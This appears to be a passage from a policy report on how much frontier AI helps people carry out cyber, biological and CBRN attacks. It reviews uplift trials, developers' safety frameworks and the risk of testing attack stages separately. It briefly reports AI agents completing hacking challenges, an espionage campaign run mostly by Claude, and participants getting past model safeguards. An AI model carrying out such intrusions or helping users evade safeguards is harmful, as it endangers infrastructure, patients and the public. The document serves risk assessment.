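The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people three attack chains to complete, involving networks, operating systems and software flaws (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

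Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Differences in whole-chain completion were generally not statistically significant. If half the participants were novices, there were about 39 novices in each group, and the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be roughly plus or minus 20 points. The results therefore do not rule out a substantial benefit for novices.

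AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills or the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either. It is also hard to interpret, because the people who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up attempts.

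RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, using models available to the public in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots failed some of these challenges despite having eight hours.

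The claim about novices is an inference, since the researchers did not report testing new participants. The inference is reasonable if the instructions really required no expertise, but a novice might not notice that an agent was stuck, or might give up while installing it. In one case, an agent also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so at least one agent had an easier start than the human participants. Attackers could gain the same advantage on a real system that its owner had only partly repaired.

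Together, the two studies suggest that using AI as an adviser rather than an agent, as in the trial, was about to become obsolete. As on the AI Security Institute's ranges, nobody responded to the attacks. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders, who may also benefit from AI.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents help experts more than novices. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as those without it, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. This was not a randomized trial, so the teams that used agents may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results.

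### Planning exercises in 2024 and 2025

RAND's 2024 exercise is often cited as evidence that AI did not help people plan biological attacks. Mouton and colleagues formed 12 main teams of three researchers, typically a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model from summer 2023. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9.

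Teams with AI scored 3.30 on average and teams without it scored 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better, so the exercise could have missed a modest benefit. The judges did not rate any plan satisfactory. The teams' skills seemed to matter more than access to AI. An additional team, whose members were skilled at getting around AI safeguards, received the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed this mainly to its careful reading of published literature. Fewer judges scored that team's plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by half a point on average.

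OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) notes that participants only had to find information, so even this result may overstate how much the model would help someone create a biological threat. Critics also objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Such corrections prevent false alarms when researchers make many comparisons, but they also make it easier to miss a real effect, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims, which would also make real effects easier to miss in small trials.

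Developers have also used expert role-play. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes an exercise in which experts in biology, chemistry and logistics played the attackers, and evaluators graded the mission plan for scientific and logistical feasibility. Grading both is sensible for the same reason as in RAND's exercise. But the experts may produce a good plan because of their own expertise, so the grade alone does not measure uplift. In its own CBRN tests, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave incremental help beyond an ordinary internet search but did not consistently get users past the most difficult steps.

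*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes an exercise in which eight operational and technical experts worked in two teams on two scenarios for six hours. An exercise this small can reveal problems, but it cannot separate the effect of AI from differences between the teams.

By 2025 some researchers at RAND were much more worried than their colleagues had been a year earlier. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) used examples of models' answers to argue that the models could already guide motivated users. Such examples can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but not how often a novice would succeed by following it.

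### Good answers and little success in the laboratory

Two studies that used some of the same mid-2025 models had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets of problems that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices ignored good answers or asked poor questions. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

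In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the physical work. Over eight weeks, 153 people attempted five tasks that required skills similar to those needed to produce a virus. They worked with harmless materials and had no instructions or teachers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

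Too few people finished for this comparison to be very informative. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a third of the time. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate probably rules out an improvement as large as the one on the computer problems, at least for these models and novices.

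Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading instructions. The models also often made mistakes when recommending materials. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project, so a novice outside the study would face further obstacles.

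Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, in which 527 participants wrote plans for CBRN attacks. Experts who did not know which plans had AI help found material uplift only for radiological threats. The help was weakest in biology, even though experts rated 19 percent of the AI-assisted biology plans as reflecting expert-level instruction. A model can therefore explain a subject well without making a novice's plan much better. After Amazon retrained the model and added protections, a repeat of the test no longer found uplift above its limits. The study covered only planning, so the experts had to guess whether each plan would work.

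| Study | People | Work | Time for each person | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three | Biological plans | Up to 80 hours | Two unnamed models from 2023 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Cyberattack chains | Up to 8 hours | Several from 2025 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Several from 2025 |
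| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory tasks | Up to 156 hours | Several from 2025 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | CBRN plans | One or two planning sessions | One unnamed, before release |

The findings have changed most for hacking. In 2026 an AI agent could do the work itself, so the user's lack of skill mattered much less. In biology, the larger trials give more reason for concern than RAND's 2024 exercise did, but they don't show that AI can enable a novice to complete the physical work. A laboratory trial with models from late 2026 might have a different result.

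### Working back from the worst outcome

Most of these studies start with a task and test whether AI makes it easier. Idaho National Laboratory's method for protecting industrial plants, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, starts with the physical outcome instead. A plant's managers and engineers first choose the few outcomes they could not accept, such as a town going without safe water for weeks. They then map the equipment, people, suppliers and information involved. Next, they work out what an attacker would need to know and reach to cause each outcome. Finally, they change the plant so that the attack would fail, preferably with a physical protection that does not depend on software.

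The method assumes that a capable attacker will eventually get into the network. AI evaluators could assume the same in some tests. If a model gets stuck in the office network, as Claude Mythos Preview first did on Cooling Tower, they could run a separate test that starts with access to the industrial network and combine the results with those of a complete run.

Starting from the outcome would also help evaluators choose what to measure. A model that writes better controller code does not make an accident more likely if a hand-operated valve prevents it. If the obstacle is understanding the plant's documents, a study could give the same documents to people standing in for engineers, with and without AI. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend focusing on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could lead to many more successful attacks. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*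 (2025) argues for adding the attacker's circumstances and the likely impact to measures of technical ability.

The method has limits as a model for AI testing. It produces a confidential analysis of one plant, while a developer needs to know the risk across thousands. It also focuses on severe outcomes and does not estimate how likely they are. An evaluator would need to analyze a few representative plants and separately estimate how many real plants resemble them.

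### Has anyone tested a mixed team?

A realistic test of a compound attack would need people who understand computer intrusion and people who understand the plant, hospital or laboratory. RAND's biological exercise combined expertise in biology, strategy and security. Google's role-play combined expertise in biology, chemistry and logistics, and Amazon's large study used technical experts alongside specialists in terrorism and crime. The published descriptions of these studies don't mention cyber specialists working with plant engineers, clinicians or biologists on one scenario. RAND's cyber trial tested hacking without a physical target. Companies or governments may have held a mixed exercise privately.

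Mixed exercises exist for training defenders. Idaho National Laboratory's Controls Laboratory is open to plant owners and government cyber teams. GridEx, a regular exercise for North American electricity companies, combines cyber and physical attacks. Christian Dameff and Jeff Tully, who studied the San Diego ransomware attack, have also run simulations in which doctors treat patients whose medical devices have been hacked. These exercises also reveal weaknesses, but they don't compare teams with and without AI.

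RAND's 2024 exercise suggests why such a comparison would be useful. The team with the lowest biology score had based its operational plan on mistaken biological assumptions, so good work in one field was wasted. An intruder in a compound attack could similarly misunderstand what a machine does. AI might catch the mistake, or it might explain the machine wrongly and make the intruder more confident. Studying hackers and engineers separately would not show which happens more often.

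### Cost, small samples and secrecy

Participants in the laboratory trial spent a total of roughly 22,600 hours in the lab, while RAND's agents finished the hacking challenges for less than $20. Developers can repeat an agent test for every new model, but a human study requires new participants each time. Newer models may also be released before a human study ends. Two came out during the laboratory trial, and the researchers let participants use them. Another researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an unannounced update, which would make it difficult to compare people tested before and after the update.

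Studies need large samples when few participants succeed. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a study would need around 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The 16 studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median total of 110 participants. Researchers can get more information from each person by counting partial progress, as the laboratory trial did. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, favours detailed observation of a few people over statistical power. Such observation can show where novices get stuck, but not how common the problem is.

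Outsiders often cannot check the results. Three of those 16 studies were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons, and only one person from an AI company agreed to be interviewed. One researcher said that developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed report could show an attacker which steps AI makes easier. But the time limit, the number of participants and the scoring rules would help an attacker little, and readers who don't know them can conclude very little from a reported lack of uplift.

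A study of attacks that combine cyber intrusion with physical or biological harm would be harder to publish safely, because its best plans would combine knowledge that is usually spread among different specialists. The organizers could use a fictional plant, store the plans securely and release only scores. They would still have to decide how closely the plant should resemble a real one, since greater realism would make the results more useful to researchers and the plans more useful to attackers.

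## How AI developers divide dangerous capabilities into separate tests

An exercise that put hackers and plant engineers on one team would not fit neatly into how AI developers organize their testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each publish a safety framework, which lists the dangers the company tests its models for and the precautions it will take as the models become more capable. All four sort these dangers into domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and set thresholds for each domain separately.

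Developers revise their frameworks often, so comparisons go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, but it uses versions that Anthropic, Google and Meta have since replaced. All twelve policies had provisions on accountability, nine dealt with how often the developer would test its models, and seven dealt with elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. These counts don't measure how strict the policies are.

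### The four frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The table uses the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose top two tiers closely match the High and Critical levels in the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Company | Domains | Cyber threshold | Biological threshold |
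|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | None in this policy | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons, or replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones |
| OpenAI | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale (tier 2), or attacks well-protected targets without human help (tier 3) | Helps novices create known threats (tier 2), or helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one (tier 3) |
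| Google | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Contributes substantially to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | The same |

Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is recent. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still listed one for the company, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and the July version has no such threshold. The company still assesses cyber risk, and it covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California law.

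The voluntary policy also addresses larger disasters than most in a compound threat model. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so a regional blackout or a refinery explosion would probably not qualify.

### Skills and outcomes

A threshold may describe what a model can do or what would happen in the world as a result. The difference matters for compound attacks because a hacking test can show that a model has reached a certain level of hacking skill, but whether the model could cause a chemical release also depends on the plant.

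OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by a model's skills. At tier 2, a model helps small organizations by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. At tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Neither description includes a physical effect.

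A model reaches OpenAI's top biological tier if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". Of OpenAI's tiers, this one comes closest to describing a chain from software to a physical product, but it does not mention a model that gets its equipment by breaking into someone else's laboratory.

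OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The cyber rating measures hacking skill, so a model could reach Critical without being able to work out which valve in a refinery matters.

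Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds by outcomes. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with major cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. To set a threshold, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

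That wording could cover an intrusion that ends in an explosion, since it does not specify the kind of harm. But Google does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars, and its framework does not describe the scenarios behind the thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of those scenarios involves machinery.

In April 2026 Google also added a lower level for CBRN threats, for harm that is "significant but not severe". There is no equivalent for cyberattacks, so a model that made it much easier to cut off the water in several towns might stay below the only cyber threshold.

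Google says that assessing risk will involve "cross-cutting capabilities such as agency, tool use, reasoning, and scientific understanding", which help in several domains. Testing them is useful, but a model's scores for tool use and for scientific understanding don't show whether it can use both in one attack.

Anthropic's biological thresholds combine a skill with an outcome. The higher one is met if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop a weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. It covers the work from design to release, including physical execution. Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, and gives energy, robotics and weapons development as examples of fields where very fast progress could be dangerous. For now it tests only AI research, partly because progress there is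 easier to assess.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the most explicitly based on outcomes. Meta starts with a set of catastrophic outcomes, develops threat scenarios that could lead to them, and identifies the capabilities each scenario requires. The scenarios distinguish between high-skill and low-skill attackers. A model's risk level depends on how much it would contribute to any of these scenarios.

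Outcomes can still be digital, however. None of the three cyber outcomes in Meta's earlier framework required damage to equipment or injury to anyone. They were the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the discovery and use of critical flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage from fraud.

### What developers report about each model

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and increasingly in longer risk reports. The rules for these reports are mostly organized by risk domain. Meta, for example, promises to describe its risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for release "for each risk domain". It published the first such report, for its model Muse Spark, together with the new framework.

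Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its policy requires each report to analyse the remaining risk from every threat model separately and then give an overall assessment. That assessment would be a natural place to discuss an attack that crosses domains, but the policy does not require this. The policy sets a minimum list of threat models, and the company can add to it.

Meta and Google could also add a combined scenario without changing their approach. Meta holds workshops to look for new catastrophic outcomes and designs new tests if it finds any. Google says it keeps looking for other domains where severe risks may arise.

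In system cards and similar reports, AI developers assess cyber risk partly with public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists nine that its members have cited. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have cited Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have cited SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Both measure work on a computer, so a high score on either would be only indirect evidence about a model's ability to attack an industrial plant.

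Some risk arguments depend less on test scores. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had therefore promised a separate report on sabotage risk for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A written argument can connect evidence from different tests, so it suits a compound threat better than a benchmark does. Anthropic has so far used this approach for the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes, which is a separate domain.

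### How Google DeepMind built its cyber tests

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed public account of how Google DeepMind chooses its cyber tests. The method is meant to find the stages of an attack that AI could make much cheaper. It uses Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of an intrusion, which Assante and Lee extended in 2015 for industrial targets.

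To identify typical attacks, the researchers first analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's own threat intelligence group. They also drew on incident databases, security companies' reports and advice from experts. They then selected kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to become easier with AI. The paper refers to seven typical attack chains but describes only six: deceptive messages, malicious software, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, attacking databases through websites, and exploiting previously unknown flaws.

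Next, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers usually struggle. For each stage, they considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge it takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.

They then worked with outside organizations to write 50 challenges aimed at these bottlenecks. Some require the model to exploit a flaw in a single system, and others require it to avoid detection or reach a goal across a simulated network. All the challenges were new, so a model could not have seen the answers in training.

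The last step is to run the challenges and combine the results into an estimate of how much cheaper the model makes attacks. In the published test, a model had 30 commands to find text hidden in the target system. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges, but none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not carry out a complete attack or give significant help with a high-impact one. Newer models have completed whole cyber ranges, so the result is far out of date, but the method does not depend on which model is tested.

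The tests do not extend to physical effects. The researchers included critical infrastructure among the targets they considered, and counted disruption to it towards an attack's severity. The paper also gives Stuxnet as an example of an attack that used unknown flaws. But it lists 32 representative challenges, and those for the final stage all involve stealing data. The other 18 challenges are variants of the 32 listed.

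This is a reasonable result of starting from real misuse. In the researchers' examples for the final stage, attackers wanted AI to find sensitive documents and copy email, and the tests reflect that. But attacks on machinery are rare, so a sample of past attempts will contain few of them, even if they would do the most harm. The researchers weighed severity as well as frequency, but they defined most of their typical attack chains by how the attacker gets in, which is the same whether the attacker wants to steal a customer list or tamper with a pump. The method has no counterpart to Assante and Lee's second stage, in which the attacker develops and tests an attack for a particular plant.

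### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The Forum's report, published in February 2026, recommends that developers start with the most severe outcomes, such as "destructive attacks on critical infrastructure", and then write detailed scenarios. Each scenario should specify the attacker, the weaknesses, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. Developers should also state what tools, skills and resources they assume the attacker needs, and update the scenarios as real attackers change their methods.

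GovAI's grid analysis follows roughly this approach, which would also work for a water system or a hospital. But the Frontier Model Forum suggests workshops of AI researchers and cybersecurity specialists, and exercises that combine AI with traditional hacking techniques. It doesn't mention plant engineers, though the "domain experts" it recommends consulting could include them. Without engineers, workshop participants could easily assume that anyone who controls a plant's computers can destroy the plant.

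The report compares four kinds of threshold. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk estimates address the danger directly but are hard to make reliably. Capability thresholds fall between these two, and most developers use them for cyber risk. Outcome thresholds connect a model to real harm, but realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to write and hard to test models against.

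The Forum found that its members broadly agree on two cyber thresholds. One is a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that carries out complete attacks by itself. A complete attack here usually means a complete computer attack. In the Forum's table of members' thresholds, only Microsoft's names critical infrastructure, although OpenAI's refers to "critical systems".

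The Forum also noted that frameworks generally include little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may gain less from AI but could do the most harm. This omission is serious for cyberattacks that cause physical harm, because states are the main suspects in the best-known cases. A state that already has good hackers might mainly want AI's help with engineering.

The Forum says no single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should consider several kinds of evidence together. The cyber abilities it lists are planning, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining wider access, and attacking a well-protected target on its own. It warns that these abilities may amplify one another. The same reasoning would apply to a model that is good at both hacking and chemistry, but the report does not discuss that case.

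### What the law requires

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which supported the law, says it gives developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures. Anthropic's summary of the law does not mention any duty to examine how risks from different domains might combine.

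OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, the document serves as the public summary of the company's safety and security framework. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. This definition is based on the harm, so it would include an attack that began in an office network and ended with an explosion.

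NotPetya cost Merck alone more than $1.3 billion, so a similar attack would qualify under a limit of this kind if a model had materially contributed to it. A ransomware attack on an American hospital would cause too few deaths to qualify, because researchers estimate about one Medicare death per attack. A hundred such attacks could together kill more people than a single disaster without any of them reaching the limit.

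The financial threshold is $1 billion, a hundredth of the $100 billion that GovAI's researchers cite for the capabilities OpenAI tracks. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The choice of threshold matters for attacks on the power grid because GovAI considered smaller attacks much easier to carry out.

A broad legal definition doesn't necessarily lead to broad tests. OpenAI assesses these risks in four categories, and an attack on a chemical plant's controls would presumably count as cyber offence. OpenAI would then rate the model on tiers that describe hacking, though its definition of the risk also includes the effects of an attack.

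### Why developers keep the domains apart

Developers mention their reasons for separate domains mostly in passing, and some reasons can only be inferred from how the frameworks operate. One reason is that separate domains make it clear who is responsible for each test. If a company has a cyber team and a biology team, each knows which tests it must run before a release and whom to ask about a surprising result. Responsibility for a combined attack could fall to both teams or to neither. Senior managers do have oversight across domains. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve each risk report, and at Meta, the chief AI officer oversees the entire process.

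Narrow tests are also easier to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can run benchmarks automatically and compare different models on the same tasks. A test that needed a mock waterworks, trained operators and several kinds of judges would be too slow to run before each release.

Grading also requires specialists. A security expert can judge a piece of attack code but may not know whether a laboratory procedure would work. Anthropic may likewise give different sections of its risk reports to different outside experts, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This should improve the review of each subject, but it may mean that no outside reviewer reads the whole report.

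Companies also want to limit who sees dangerous information. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share its complete risk reports with all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised to share them with at least 200 employees, because some contents might be too sensitive. OpenAI says nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". A team studying combined attacks would need access to material from several domains, which these restrictions are meant to prevent.

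Different dangers may need different safeguards. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be a better defence against manipulation than tests beforehand. Google recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach its cyber and CBRN thresholds, but for different reasons. Google's concern with CBRN is that defences against some threats are hard to build, so a leaked model could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, it argues against stricter and more expensive security because automated defences and changes in society could reduce the harm. This argument is more persuasive for office software, which companies can update quickly, than for industrial controllers, which are older and harder to update.

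## Whether separate tests miss combined attacks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all assess models one domain at a time. This is a problem only if a model can stay below the threshold in every domain and still make a combined attack much easier. Past incidents don't show whether that happens, because nobody has publicly documented an attack in which AI contributed to physical harm. But simple arithmetic can show when separate tests would be misleading.

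### The cases compared

The last two rows of the table are a laboratory test and a written scenario. The others are real.

| Case | Entry | Process knowledge needed | AI's documented role | Harm | Limiting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Contractors' laptops and memory sticks | A great deal | None | Perhaps 1,000 broken centrifuges | Spare centrifuges, and attackers who wanted slow damage |
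| Ukrainian power cut, 2015 | Deceptive emails to office staff | Some | None | 225,000 customers without power for hours | Manual operation |
| Triton, 2017 | Office network | A great deal | None | Two refinery shutdowns | Faulty attack software and cautious safety controllers |
| NotPetya at Merck, 2017 | Software that spread from Ukraine | None | None | Vaccine production stopped for months | Doses borrowed from a government stockpile |
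| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016 to 2021 | Hospital networks | None | None | An estimated 69 to 76 Medicare deaths | Paper records and care at other hospitals |
| Espionage campaign, disclosed in 2025 | Intrusions run mostly by Claude | None | 80 to 90 percent of the work | Stolen information | No physical stage |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet | Little | None | Flooding, low pressure, boil-water notices | Manual operation, and possibly the attackers' aims |
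| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Known weaknesses | Attackers still gathering it | Wrote attack code | None reported | Attackers still preparing |
| Booz Allen's laboratory test, 2026 | Edge of the test network | Unclear | Carried out the attack | None, though equipment moved | Isolated laboratory |
| GovAI's power grid scenario | Computer networks | A great deal | Hypothetical | $100 billion in damage | Operational capacity |

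Separate tests would probably miss more when an attack requires expertise beyond hacking. Ransomware in a hospital requires no medical knowledge, so the intrusion is nearly the whole attack, and a good cyber test covers most of what AI could add. Triton required an intrusion and a detailed understanding of a safety controller. A cyber test would cover only part of what AI could add to an attack like that, and none of the four developers has a separate industrial domain in which to test the rest.

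### How the chances multiply

An attack chain succeeds only if every necessary stage does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* expresses this as a product. For three stages, with the vertical bar meaning "given", it is:

P(chain) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2)

Suppose an attack has three stages, and each has a 0.2 chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded. (All the numbers here are invented.) The whole attack then has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, chance of succeeding. If a new AI model doubles the chance at every stage to 0.4, the chance for the whole attack rises to 0.064, eight times as high. Three teams that each tested one stage would each report only a doubling.

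The best argument that separate tests understate danger assumes that all the stages improve together. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, expect the biological capabilities of concern to improve together to some degree, and say this needs more study. Planning and tool use help with many kinds of work, so some improvement across domains is likely too. But stages that depend on materials or access to a site may hardly change, however good the model becomes.

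The three separate results also provide most of the information needed to notice the eightfold rise, since anyone who has them all can multiply them. The rise could still be missed if each team compares only its own result with its own threshold and no threshold applies to the product.

### When one stage is the bottleneck

If one stage of a three-stage chain has a 0.01 chance of success and the other two have 0.2 each, the whole chain succeeds with a probability of 0.0004. A model that made the two easier stages certain would raise this to only 0.01. A developer who has measured the hard stage well therefore knows the upper limit for the chain and may not need to test the other stages.

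Whether that limit is reassuring depends on how many people try and how bad a success would be. If the chance of success per attempt rose 25-fold, from 0.0004 to 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would rise from about 4 percent to 63 percent. That might be tolerable if a success meant a brief disruption, but it would not be if a success meant a disaster.

The limit also no longer applies if attackers can get around the hard stage. If either of two independent methods is enough to pass the stage, the chance of passing it is the sum of their chances minus the product. If the hard method has a 0.01 chance of working and the alternative has a 0.2 chance, the chance of passing the stage is 0.208, and the limit for the chain rises about twentyfold.

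Much of the disagreement about separate tests is over whether skill in one domain might help an attacker get around obstacles that a test in another domain treats as fixed. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing several domains with one method, assumes an attacker who has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory resources. This assumption fits most novices well, but a score based on it is little evidence of what an attacker could do if they already had access to a laboratory, however they got it. If skill in one domain never changes the obstacles in another, separate tests of the bottlenecks should work well.

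### What separate tests leave out

To test a single stage of an attack, researchers put the target system into the required state and give the model the access it would have gained earlier. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI systems for penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses), points out that these starting conditions are idealized. They also cut off the flow of information between stages. In a real attack, the model has to identify early on which details will matter later and keep track of them. Adding more single-stage tasks doesn't solve this. One benchmark in the review has 346 tasks, but a model still begins each stage from a state researchers have prepared.

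An error at one stage of an attack can also affect later stages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* counts each stage as either a success or a failure, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. An intruder may get in but leave identifiable traces that make the later stages harder, and a test of entry alone would record this as a full success.

Mistakes in one field are harder to notice when they affect work in another. In RAND's 2024 biological exercise, for example, one team based its operational plan on mistaken biology. A mixed team might catch such mistakes, but separate scores for hackers and biologists cannot show how often it would.

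AI tools, like people, can be combined. Pannu and colleagues found that no study had yet assessed how "stacking" language models, biological AI models and robots changes the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes biological tests that covered two kinds of task at chosen stages. The researchers left out other abilities, including language models' use of biological tools, because there were no standard benchmarks for them, but acknowledged that these abilities might matter a great deal. The lack of such a test reflects the difficulty of measuring the ability and is not evidence that the ability is harmless.

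Information gets lost and errors accumulate across the steps of a combined attack, which makes it less likely to succeed than the scores on separate tests suggest. Combined tools and teams with a good mix of skills could make it more likely to succeed. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether separate tests make a model look too safe or too dangerous.

### The Beam evaluation

Scores on separate tasks can overstate danger. Before the AI company Reflection released its open-weight model Beam in November 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave Beam private challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, attacking networks, avoiding detection and carrying out longer operations. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's average success rate on single tasks ranged from 43 to 60 percent depending on the category, but it completed none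 of the end-to-end scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks but did not materially change the cyber threat.

If a chain consisted of three independent tasks of this kind, Beam would finish it between 8 and 22 percent of the time, although the single-task figures alone might suggest that it was about halfway to a complete attack. With ten tasks, even a 60 percent chance at each would give a success rate of about 0.6 percent. Multiplying the probabilities could therefore explain much of the gap, even if Beam had no special difficulty connecting one stage to the next.

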